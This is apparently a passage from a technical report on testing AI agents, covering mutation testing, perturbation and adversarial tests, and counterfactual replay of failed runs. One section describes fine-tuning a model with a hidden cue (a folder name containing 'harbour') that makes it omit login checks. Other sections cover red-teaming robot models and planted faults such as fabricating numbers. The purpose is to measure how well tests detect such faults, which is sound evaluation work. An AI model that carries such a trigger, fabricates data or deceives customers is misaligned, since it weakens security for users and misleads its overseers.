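Fixed rules such as "delete an instruction" don't produce every mistake that a careless developer might make. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, had a model write the faults instead. Without seeing the tests, the model rewrote an agent's finished instructions to introduce a fault it had been given a description of, such as skipping the identity check or revealing personal data on request.

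A rewritten prompt may not change the agent's behaviour, since the agent might still check identities by default. So Rehan ran an activation probe on each mutant, a separate test case that checks whether the fault appears in the agent's behaviour. If the fault didn't appear within five attempts, Rehan excluded it from the score. In all, 87% of the intended faults took effect.

The study covered four agents, with six or seven deliberate faults each. On average, the test suites for the first versions of the agents caught between 86% and 100% of the faults, and the suites for the second versions caught all of them. With so few faults per agent, missing one lowers the score by about 14 points, so the individual misses are more informative than the percentages. In both successful runs with an on-call assistant, the tests didn't detect that it had stopped consulting the written procedure for an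 incident. In one of three runs with a data analyst agent, they didn't detect that it was making up numbers. An engineer can write a test for each of these faults.

The scores are probably too high. The model that wrote the tests worked from the full specification, which includes the list of intended faults, and the paper doesn't say whether Rehan removed the list first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, so the test writer and the fault writer may have had the same blind spots. A single failed test, run once, counted as a detection. If an unaltered agent had a 1% chance of failing each test in a suite of 47, it would fail at least one 38% of the time.

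### Mutants that change nothing

Mutants that behave exactly like the original are called equivalent. In the airline service, for example, the two specialists have identical instructions, so swapping them changes nothing. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software detected this and generated no such mutants.

Comparing configuration files isn't enough to judge the harder cases. Three of the 14 operators (making a tool fail, swapping instructions and clearing them) leave the list of agents, permissions and hand-offs unchanged, so anyone comparing only those lists would class the resulting mutants as equivalent. When the researchers ran these 174 mutants, 142 behaved differently enough for a test to detect by outcome.

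An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so a mutant is equivalent to the original only if it takes every course of action as often as the original does. No finite number of runs can establish that. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it.

Bhardwaj's practical rule is to presume that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. With fewer runs, more mutants will look equivalent, so weaker testing can produce a higher score. Suppose a suite detects 70 of 100 mutants, and the tester dismisses 20 of the other 30 as equivalent after a handful of runs. The score rises from 70% to 70/80, or 87.5%. Rehan acknowledges that activation probes carry a similar risk, because some of the excluded 13% may be faults that neither the probe nor the tests could reveal.

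A tester can limit the effect of doubtful mutants by reporting the score both with and without them. Excluding a mutant outright requires a reason, such as proof that the model receives identical text and the tools behave identically.

### Do planted faults predict real ones?

Mutation scores matter only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. Evidence from ordinary software supports one version of this claim fairly well, but the evidence for another version is disputed.

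*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also detected mutants that the previous tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% had no connection to mutants.

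A later study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), found a similar figure for 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70% of them, mutation testing would have revealed a gap in the tests when the bug was introduced, and the test that developers later wrote for the bug would have closed that gap. The researchers also examined 50 of the remaining bugs. No obvious mutation operator could have helped with 23 of these, which included subtle changes to configurations or environments. Hidden dependencies involve the same sort of detail, so mutation testing may also miss gaps in the tests for them.

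Whether a higher score means a better suite is more controversial. Large suites catch more mutants and more real faults because they contain more tests. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that the correlation between mutants caught and real faults caught became weak when the suites compared were of equal size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the score was noise. Yet the suites with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

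Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that nobody builds a suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random, and that researchers shouldn't treat size as a separate cause to hold constant. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still calls the mutation score a contested proxy. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that a suite will catch 90% of real faults, though an undetected mutant is still useful for finding a missing test. Size also matters for the airline study's comparison, since its full suite had ten times as many tests as its random one.

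None of the three agent papers compares the detection of planted faults with the detection of real ones. AgentAssay has a theorem that a suite with a mutation score of at least τ will detect a real regression with probability at least

τ × (1 − exp(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ is the size of the regression's effect and δ₀ depends on the average effect of one mutation. With τ = 0.9 and δ = δ₀, this gives 57%. But the theorem assumes that complex faults are linked to simple ones, and Bhardwaj states that nobody has validated this at scale for agents.

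The assumption is more plausible for some faults than for others. Permissions and hand-offs consist of ordinary code and settings, which people break in familiar ways, so the evidence from software may apply to them reasonably well. But an operator has no line of code to alter for a model's tendency to follow a word in a file path. A company could test the assumption with its own records. It would rebuild agents that broke in the past, as the Google researchers did with bugs, and check whether mutants would have exposed the gap in its tests beforehand.

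### Planting a known dependency

To learn how often a perturbation test finds a hidden dependency, a tester needs agents whose dependencies are already known. One way to make such an agent is to train a model to respond to a particular cue. Yang and colleagues showed that this is possible with an irrelevant tag that made a model search the web on maths problems.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open model on examples of web services that include a login check unless the folder name contains the word "harbour". The developer also trains a second copy as a control, using the same examples but assigning the folder names at random. Both copies have seen the word and the missing login checks equally often, but only the first has learned to connect them.

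Training may not have produced the intended effect, as Yang and colleagues found when they made the link between cue and task less consistent. So the developer next measures the dependency directly, as TDAD does with its activation probes. The developer runs both models on new tasks with and without the word and records the difference in login checks.

Someone who doesn't know the cues or which models are shams should then run the perturbation test. They should choose which features to vary and report any dependency they find, as they would for a normal agent. In an invented example with 20 planted cues and 20 shams, the test finds 14 of the cues and raises a false alarm on 2 of the shams. Even with 40 trained models, the estimates are rough. The estimated detection rate is 70% (95% interval about 48% to 85%), and the false alarm rate is 10% (95% interval about 3% to 30%).

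A missed cue can mean that the tester never varied it, or that they varied it but ran too few tasks to see the effect. These need different remedies, so the results should separate them:

P(found) = P(feature varied) × P(effect detected | feature varied).

If testers vary the right feature 30% of the time and detect its effect in 80% of those cases, they find 24% of the dependencies. More runs could raise this to 30% at most, while a better list of features could raise it much further. If the developer picks cues from the testers' list, the testers always vary the right feature, so the experiment measures only statistical power.

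A quicker method is to write the dependency into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to omit the login check in any folder with "harbour" in its name. This takes minutes and is enough to show whether the harness, the variants and the scoring work. But an agent may follow such an instruction almost every time and mention it in its reasoning, so the dependency is probably easier to find than one that arose by accident.

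Trained cues may not match natural dependencies either. Andrews (2005) found that faults generated by mutation operators resembled real ones, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A cue that a developer invents could be easier or harder to detect than a natural dependency, depending on how obscure it is and how strongly the model responds to it. It helps to plant effects of several sizes, say 10, 20 and 40 percentage points, and to include some cues that testers have already found in real agents, such as folder names and account names. The detection rate for each size then indicates how large a dependency a clean result can rule out. If a test finds nearly all the 40-point effects but few of the 10-point ones, a clean result from it is good evidence against a large dependency on the features it varied, but weak evidence against a small one.

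## When to use adversarial attacks or counterfactual replay instead

A perturbation test estimates how much a chosen feature changes an agent's behaviour on average. Someone who has to protect an agent from attackers needs an adversarial test instead, which searches for the most harmful change. Counterfactual replay is more useful for finding out what went wrong in a single failed run, because it restarts the recorded run from one step with something changed.

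The three methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose an agent always books the cheaper flight for Bob in the original environment. A tester builds 20 variants of the search results, none of which should affect the booking, and the agent always succeeds in 19 of them. The remaining variant shows one flight per page, with the cheaper flight on page two. The agent never opens page two, so it always books the flight at 500.

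Write S(v) for the agent's success rate in variant v, and v₀ for the original. A perturbation test with m variants estimates the mean loss:

(1/m) × Σ [S(v₀) − S(vᵢ)] = 5 percentage points.

An adversarial test looks for the lowest success rate among the set V of variants that an attacker could produce:

min S(v) over v in V = 0%, a loss of 100 points.

Counterfactual replay starts from one failed run. Here the agent searched for flights (step 1), booked the one at 500 (step 2) and told Bob that it had booked the cheapest (step 3). The tester restores the environment to its state just before step k, replaces the agent's action with another one, a′, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this gives a distribution of the outcome Y:

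P(Y | h, do(aₖ = a′)),

where h is the recorded history before step k. If the tester replaces the booking at step 2 with a request for page two, the agent goes on to book the flight at 300. Changing only the message at step 3 leaves Bob on the wrong flight. The run therefore went wrong at step 2, which neither the 5 points nor the 100 would have told anyone.

### Random and optimised changes to the same robots

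*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models on LIBERO with objects rotated, a light moved, or an ordinary image such as a barcode placed on the table. The settings for these changes were either random or optimised to make the robot fail. The table shows average failure rates in per cent.

| Change | π0.5, random | π0.5, optimised | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, optimised |
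|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – | 4.7 | – |
| Rotated objects | 35.0 | 86.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Image on the table | 12.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
| Lighting | 5.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 48.0 |

π0.5 failed less often than OpenVLA-OFT under random rotations but more often under optimised ones. A company could reasonably choose π0.5 if it expects accidents, or OpenVLA-OFT if it expects sabotage.

The harmful settings were also quite specific. On one group of tasks, optimised rotations made π0.5 fail 98% of the time. When Liu and colleagues spread the rotations ten times more widely around the same centre, the failure rate dropped to 18%, the same as for random rotations. They conclude that the models are vulnerable to particular configurations rather than to variation in general. That seems too strong, since random rotations alone raised π0.5's average failure rate from 4% to 35%.

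Some rotations may also have made the task harder for any robot, for example by leaving a cup on its side. But training π0.5 on worst-case scenes lowered its failure rate under optimised rotations from 85.8% to 56.8%, which suggests that many of those scenes were solvable.

### Why a successful attack may matter little in ordinary use

How much a dependency lowers an agent's success rate in ordinary use depends on how often the triggering variant occurs. The booking agent's fault lowers its overall success rate by 0.1 percentage points if one customer in a thousand sees one flight per page, but by 50 points if half the customers use a phone app that always shows one flight per page. An adversarial search gives the same result in both cases. The plain average over 20 variants gets the loss wrong in both cases because it weights every variant equally.

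Calling changes "random" therefore means little unless the tester states the range they were drawn from. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. When they drew settings close to LIBERO's defaults, they found hundreds of scenes in which the π0-FAST model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. When they drew from the whole permitted range, they found no such scenes, because the model failed consistently.

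A search also tends to find broken variants, since an impossible task produces the most failures. The fairness checks that a perturbation test needs are therefore even more important here. Zhao and colleagues used a program that moved objects back when a change had made the instruction false, for instance when the bowl "next to the plate" was no longer near it. They also kept only scenes in which the robot had succeeded at least once.

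Luck can exaggerate the worst result, just as it exaggerates the largest effect in a screen of many features. If an agent has a 90% success rate in each of 20 variants and a tester runs each variant five times, there is an 82% chance that at least one will show a success rate of 60% or lower. In the robot data, every randomly found scene that Zhao and colleagues kept for π0.5 had at most three successes in its first four runs, or 75%. When they reran a held-out sample of those scenes, π0.5 succeeded 77.4% of the time, so some of the original failures were bad luck. As with a screen, the remedy is to rerun the worst variant and report only the new result.

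### Why a good average gives no security

An attacker can choose which variant the agent sees. A rival airline that controls how its flights appear in the search results could put every customer on page one, so the booking agent's 95% average would be no protection. Even an unskilled attacker who tries 50 random layouts from the example has a 92% chance of hitting the bad one at least once.

Resistance to adversarial attacks is usually called adversarial robustness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the highest risk over all permitted attacks, and distinguishes it from stability, which measures how little a model's output changes under small alterations to its input. Robustness therefore depends heavily on which attacks are permitted. An airline can write its own flight descriptions but can't rename the account the agent runs under,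 so a test of security against airlines should vary only the descriptions. A test against a malicious insider would permit more attacks.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that an agent is secure, because the agent may do worse in environments the search didn't reach. π0.5 succeeded 55.0% of the time on scenes that Zhao and colleagues found by searching only for failures, but 38.0% of the time on scenes they found by searching for variety as well. Running only the simpler search would have missed many of the harder scenes.

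Fixing the failures that a search finds may leave others in place. After training on its own successes in the varied scenes, π0.5 improved from 38.0% to 81.8% success on held-out scenes of that kind, but only from 55.0% to 58.0% on scenes from the simpler search. Its success rate on the default tasks fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

### Replaying a failed run

Developers often ask a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the step at fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on the Who&When benchmark was only about 14%, although later methods have done better. The agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out, so a reader can easily blame the wrong step.

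Shah's method changes one step and runs the agent forward from there. The table shows its five interventions applied to step 2 of Bob's failed booking.

| Intervention | What changes | In Bob's run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent chooses again, with nothing else altered | It decides again what to do after seeing page one |
| Action | The tester chooses the action | The agent opens page two instead of booking |
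| Observation | The tester alters a tool's reply | The search returns both flights on one page |
| Context | The tester edits what the agent reads | The request adds a reminder to check every page |
| Policy | Another model takes over | A different model continues from page one |

Altering the observation is a perturbation test at one moment of one run. Shah's method for assigning blame relies on resampling, which would be useless here because this agent books the flight at 500 every time it gets the choice. To explain a failure that never varies, a tester has to force a different action or show the agent something different.

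Suppose a less consistent agent opens page two in 60% of runs, and the tester has the record of a run in which it didn't. One continuation from each step would give a poor estimate of the failure rate, so Shah runs many and calculates an interval for the rate. With 20 continuations from step 2, the tester might see 8 failures, or 40% (95% interval 22% to 61%). From step 3, all 20 would fail (84% to 100%), because the agent has already made the booking.

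When step 1 is resampled, the agent repeats the same search, sees the same page and decides again whether to open page two, so about 40% of these continuations also fail. Although there was nothing wrong with the search, it looks as responsible as the booking. Resampling any step makes the agent choose again at every later step, so an irrelevant early step appears to have the effect of the important one.

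Shah picks the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment, which here is step 2. The rule is sensible, but it finds the last good chance to rescue the run, which may come after the original mistake. If the agent sometimes checked the price again before paying, the point of commitment would move to the payment. The rule can also miss a small effect. If choosing again at some step rescues 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 continuations will include no rescue.

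Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if the agent skips both page two and a final price check, and that it independently makes each mistake 30% of the time when it chooses again. If the agent makes both choices again, the run fails 9% of the time. If the tester holds one mistake in place, it fails 30% of the time, and with both in place it always fails. Holding the page-two mistake in place therefore raises the failure rate by 21 percentage points when the agent is free to make the price check, and by 70 points when the skipped check is also held in place. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the two to give 45.5 points. Skipping the price check gets the same credit, and together the two mistakes account for the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%.

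Shah tested this on an artificial run with the same structure plus an irrelevant step, and estimated 44, 45 and about 0 points. Another artificial run, with one decisive step, confirmed the point-of-commitment rule. These runs were a good first test because the correct answers were known, but they had only a few steps and no language model. The method also needs tools without real side effects, because replaying a refund step 20 times could otherwise refund the customer 20 times.

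### Would the run have recovered anyway?

Changing a step can seem to repair a failed run that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this effect in a simulated retailer's back office. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each model to choose one step and propose a replacement action. They then restored the run to that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they repeated the process with the agent's original action, then subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

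The best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 points over the placebo, though none of the differences between models was significant after adjusting for multiple tests. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded without any correction. The researchers had selected these failed runs because the runs rarely recovered. The same runs succeeded only 3.5% of the time when restarted just before the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Selection may explain part of this gap, but recovery depends on where the run restarts, so the placebo has to restart at the same step as the correction.

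In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Several models replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash's diagnosis led it to change a refund one step earlier instead, which lowered the success rate from three in five to zero.

A successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would give an operator the right refund, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure should probably look at step 5.

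Many failed runs contain no single action after which success was no longer possible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looked for such an action in 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. Replay can still repair such a run by replacing the decision to stop.

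### The case for executed counterfactuals

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, November 2026) proposes a reporting standard. Under this standard, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the run to an intermediate state, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. A less demanding method is also acceptable if it has been validated against evidence of this kind.

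There is good reason to distrust labels that come only from reading a run. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always blames the last step, without reading the run, agreed with such labels 67% to 96% of the time. The rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark in which choosing the last step that contains any written reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, so a model could score well on such data without understanding the failures.

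Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four changes a tester can make to an agent's history: correcting the agent's earlier errors, inserting an error, attributing the same words to a different source, and substituting neutral text of the same length. The neutral text helps test a claim that past mistakes confused the agent, because a long history might have confused it even without mistakes.

Editing the history doesn't undo what the agent did. If the tester deletes the agent's mistaken booking from the record that the agent reads, the booking remains in the airline's database, and the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To learn the full effect of the mistake, the tester has to restart the run from before it, or change the record and the database together.

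The standard also requires testers to measure whether a restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states in an environment where tools fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved file left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed this, since the five copies of each state always agreed. With the position restored, all 24 states matched the original run.

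None of these differences changed the final result, because the experiment used a fixed program that retried until it succeeded. A language model might have reacted to the extra tool failures, but nobody has measured this.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a similar problem. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random numbers before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. On database changes and test results alone, the counts were 66 and 70. But in one case both replays passed every check, and the same password-reset request then wrote different data in each. Matching outputs are good evidence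 about the run so far, but weaker evidence about what a changed continuation will do.

The proposed standard is right for causal claims, and the work it requires is manageable for important failures. Applying it to every label in a large collection of runs would be excessive, and a reader's guess is still a quick way to decide which of those failures to replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the full standard.

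### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

Despite its name, counterfactual replay usually measures the effect of an intervention. It shows how often runs would succeed from a given point if something were changed. A strict counterfactual is about whether the one run that happened would have succeeded with that change and the same random outcomes.

Suppose an agent opens page two half the time, and a reminder in the request raises this to 60%. The tester has a run without the reminder in which the agent skipped page two. In fresh continuations with the reminder, the agent opens page two 60% of the time. But if the reminder never causes the agent to skip the page, it changes the decision in only 10 of every 100 runs, all of them among the 50 in which the agent would otherwise have skipped it. The chance that the reminder would have made the agent open the page in this particular run is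 therefore 10/50, or 20%.

To answer the strict question for a language model, a tester needs a description of its luck. A common one, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses, writes the choice of each token as

token = the v with the largest ℓᵥ + Uᵥ,

where ℓᵥ is the score the model gives to token v and Uᵥ is random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The tester works out which noise values are consistent with the recorded text, changes the prompt or the model, and generates again with the same noise. If the software saved the noise during the original run, as in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), the tester can reuse it directly.

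Counterfactual replay is rarely possible on hosted models because the tester needs the scores for every token and control over the sampling noise, and most services provide neither. Even a fixed random seed may not help, for the same reasons that runs differ at temperature zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Four replies is a very small sample, and the service may have ignored the seed, but Shah also expects exact replay only from a local model.

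For most engineering purposes this matters little. Someone deciding whether to add the reminder wants to know how often it will help in future, which is the 60% figure. The 20% figure is more relevant to a dispute about who was to blame for one incident. It also depends on the assumed form of the noise, since sampling methods that produce the same probabilities can imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run.

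### Comparing actions by meaning

Runs diverge quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so comparing them step by step soon stops making sense. For conversations, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) avoids this problem by changing one of the model's replies and keeping the user's later messages as recorded. However, a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

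Reusing the noise for each token has a related problem, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with a text adventure in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025). An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. The token-level method makes "2" more likely again, so it tends to show a cautious agent acting bravely.

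The alternative adds a variable for what an action means, such as whether it is cautious. From the recorded action, the method infers the randomness that led to that meaning. It then works out which meaning the same randomness would have produced in the new situation, and chooses among the actions that fit. If the agent hid from the bear in the recording, it becomes more likely to avoid the lion in the replay, whatever number that option has. The method only needs samples from the model, so it also works with hosted models.

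In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level one. Their method is designed to preserve the profession, so some advantage was almost guaranteed. The models were also small and old, and the paper gives only illustrative cases of agents making choices in a game. The idea is still useful for replay. A tester studying Bob's booking could classify each action as "looks at more flights" or "books without looking", and so treat "next page" and "show more results" as the same decision.

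A category as broad as "uses the website" would hide the mistake, because it would cover both opening page two and booking the wrong flight. But categories so narrow that they separate every difference in wording would bring back the original problem.

### Another meaning of "counterfactual evaluation"

In work on recommendation and decision systems, "counterfactual evaluation" often means estimating how well a new policy would do from data that an old policy collected, without running the new one. Another name for this is off-policy evaluation. The simplest estimate reweights each recorded outcome rᵢ by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded action aᵢ in situation xᵢ:

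(1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Suppose an old booking agent opened page two in 200 of 1,000 runs, and succeeded in all 200 but failed in the rest. A new agent would open it 80% of the time instead of 20%, so each success counts four times, and the new agent's estimated success rate is 800/1,000, or 80%. If the old agent had never opened page two, the data would contain no examples of what happens when an agent does. Long runs are difficult too, because the ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities multiply across steps. A ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives one run a weight of 1,024.

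The two meanings are easy to confuse because they share some mathematics. The noise model in the token-level method comes from a 2019 paper by Oberst and Sontag on off-policy evaluation.

### Choosing a method

A team preparing an agent for ordinary use should usually start with perturbation tests, because they show which kinds of change matter and how much. *AgentPerturb* (2026), for example, made three types of change to four parts of what agents read, and found that where a change was made mattered more than its type. A search for the single worst change wouldn't have revealed that pattern. If strangers can write any of what the agent reads, the team also needs adversarial tests. Replay is for failures that have already happened and are serious enough to justify the computation. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* had 66 steps on average, so running 20 continuations from every step of a run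 that long would mean 1,320 partial runs.

The results of one method can also suggest tests to run with another. If an attack succeeds, perturbations around it will show whether the weakness is narrow, as it was for the rotated objects, or likely to affect ordinary users. If replay traces Bob's wrong booking to the unopened page, a perturbation test can vary the number of results per page across many booking tasks and measure how often the agent makes the same mistake.

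| Method | Question | Needs | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | How does behaviour change on average when this feature varies? | Fair variants, many tasks and a realistic mix of conditions | Mean difference with an interval | Treating a small average loss as proof of security |
| Adversarial test | What is the worst that a permitted change can do? | A stated set of permitted changes, a search method and fresh runs to confirm the result | The most harmful change found, which may not be the worst possible | Treating a rare failure as common, or a failed search as proof of security |
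| Counterfactual replay | What caused the outcome of this run? | A complete record, a restorable environment, repeated continuations and a placebo at the same step | Distribution of outcomes after changing one step | Treating a step that can repair the run as the original cause |

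## How far the method extends to open-ended tasks

There is good evidence that perturbation tests work on bookings, bug fixes and product choices, but much less that they work on open-ended tasks such as writing a research report, building software over several months or running a shop. These tasks have many acceptable results and no complete automatic check of success, unlike a flight booking, which has one right result that a short program can recognise.

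A task's length and its openness are separate problems, and most studies deal with only one of them. An agent may spend days making a program run faster, but a timer can measure the result exactly. Summarising three news articles takes seconds, but no program can check whether the summary is good.

### Why exact comparison breaks down

The action metamorphic relations in *ReliabilityBench* need a checker that returns 1 or 0 for each end state. Nobody can write a checker for research reports that returns 1 for every good report and 0 for every bad one. When the task is running a business, the final bank balance is easy to measure, but it depends on luck as well as on the agent's decisions, and the agent can raise it by deceiving customers.

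Comparing a report from before a change with one from after doesn't show whether the change had an effect, because two reports would differ even if nothing had changed. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity prompt to Google's research agent ten times. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web pages. A typical report named 162 things and cited 79 pages, so two typical reports had about 35 names and one or two citations in common. The study covers one product and one prompt, and imperfect matching of names may have lowered the overlap somewhat. Still, a tester who changed a file name and then found an overlap of 0.12 would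 have no evidence of an effect.

Small differences also compound over a long run. Suppose a perturbation has a 1% chance of changing the agent's choice at each step. Over 200 steps, about 87% of runs will contain at least one changed choice, and each changed choice alters what the agent sees next.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, gave a coding agent 13 research and engineering tasks, such as packing shapes tightly and designing a tiny image classifier. Some runs lasted up to 107 hours. On one task, eight runs with the same model and starting point ended with best scores between 68.3 and 100. Each run tended to settle on one approach early and use the rest of its budget to refine it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that gains from routine engineering recurred when Claude Opus 4.6 repeated a task. But on one benchmark the gain depended on a non-obvious reformulation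 of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs.

This variation makes effects hard to detect. Across the 13 tasks in *Fork-and-Flush*, the scores of single runs had an average standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting a change of 0.1 in the average score on one such task would take about 106 runs of each version.

### What one feature costs

The paired test described earlier needs 108 pairs, or 216 runs, to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. At an assumed $50 a run, testing one feature costs $10,800. A company about to deploy an agent widely might pay that to test one important feature, but not to test every feature on a long list. With 20 features and a correction for multiple tests, the tester needs 206 tasks. Even if all 20 comparisons share one set of original runs, that is 206 × 21 = 4,326 runs, or $216,300.

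These figures assume that only 14% of tasks have different results in the two versions. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, shows that this can be too low. When two cheaper agents repeated tasks with nothing changed except random noise, the result differed from the first attempt in 37 of 320 cases (12%). For the two leading agents, which solved about half their tasks, the published variance implies a difference in about 25% of cases. If 25% of pairs differed in the perturbation test and the net fall was still 10 points, the test would need about 194 tasks and cost $19,400.

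The cost of a run varies widely. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 AI research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The average cost of a run ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7, so 216 runs would cost about $840 with LongCat-2.0 and $19,400 with Claude Opus 4.7. The budgets in *Fork-and-Flush* were roughly $60 to $1,000 a run, so 216 runs would cost between $13,000 and $216,000. Suitable tasks may be even harder to find than the money, because the test needs 108 different tasks and the two studies have 36 and 13.

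Large effects are much cheaper to find. If a change lowers the success rate by 30 points, with 32% of tasks flipping to failure and 2% flipping to success, about 28 tasks are enough, at a cost of $2,800. A tester can also save each run just before the agent encounters the feature being tested and restart both versions from there. This avoids paying twice for the first part of the run and removes any differences that arose before the change. Like counterfactual replay, it requires an environment that the tester can restore, and it can't help with an account name that the agent sees from the first step.

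### Comparing the text of the reasoning

When there is no end state to check, a tester can measure whether the agent's reasoning stays similar across versions of a task. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* did this with 19 science and mathematics problems and seven models. Each problem came in eight versions, the original and seven variants that included a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, a longer text and a shorter one. A small language model converted each answer and a reference solution into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the answer's score was the similarity between the two lists. An answer counted as stable if its score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was stable in 79.6% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 27.0%.

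This is weak evidence about robustness. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so ordinary variation between runs could explain many of the changes. The percentages match counts out of 152, which is 19 × 8, so they apparently include the unchanged version. Answers also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but by its own measure the larger model was more stable in two of the three families with more than one size. The larger Hermes model was stable in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the smaller one, and the larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5%, compared with 27.0%.

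Text similarity is also the wrong measure for most purposes. "The drug works" and "the drug does not work" are similar sentences with opposite meanings, while two correct proofs of the same theorem may share little wording. The 19 problems had reference answers, so checking the agent's answers against them would have been more informative.

Cai and colleagues used a better method to compare the approaches taken in different runs. They had a model rewrite each program as a fixed-format description of what it does, to remove similarities that came only from coding style. A model then judged which of two descriptions was closer to a third. A map built from these judgements correctly predicted 85% of held-out judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester could use this method to check whether a perturbation moves an agent towards a different approach, but not to find out which approach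 is better.

### Checking an agent's answers against one another

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested in *MetaSpace* whether a model's answers about one scene were consistent with each other. They took images from 158 recorded runs of household robots, robot arms and drones, then asked six models about directions, distances and sizes. If a model answers that the lamp is east of the sofa, it should also answer that the sofa is west of the lamp. If it then answers that the table is north of the lamp, it should place the table north-east of the sofa. The tester can apply these rules without knowing where the objects are.

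The models broke the rules in 43% to 54% of 30,300 tests. Their average scores were between 0.44 and 0.52 out of 1, while five people who took a tenth of the tests scored 0.96, so the rules rarely penalise sensible answers. Reviewers judged 1,080 of the errors found by MetaSpace and five other benchmarks to be important for a robot's work. MetaSpace detected 988 of these, compared with 35 for the benchmark that relied mainly on task success.

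The remaining 92 errors (8.5%) were wrong answers that agreed with one another. For example, a model that always reverses east and west passes the symmetry test. The true share of missed errors is probably higher, because the 1,080 don't include errors that every method missed.

Some open-ended work has rules of this kind. A shop's closing stock should equal its opening stock plus purchases minus sales and losses, and the percentages in a report's summary should match its tables. A tester could count how often an agent breaks such rules in the original environment and the variant. But the parts of an argument rarely constrain one another as tightly as positions in a room do, so these checks cover only a fraction of what makes a report good.

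### Model judges

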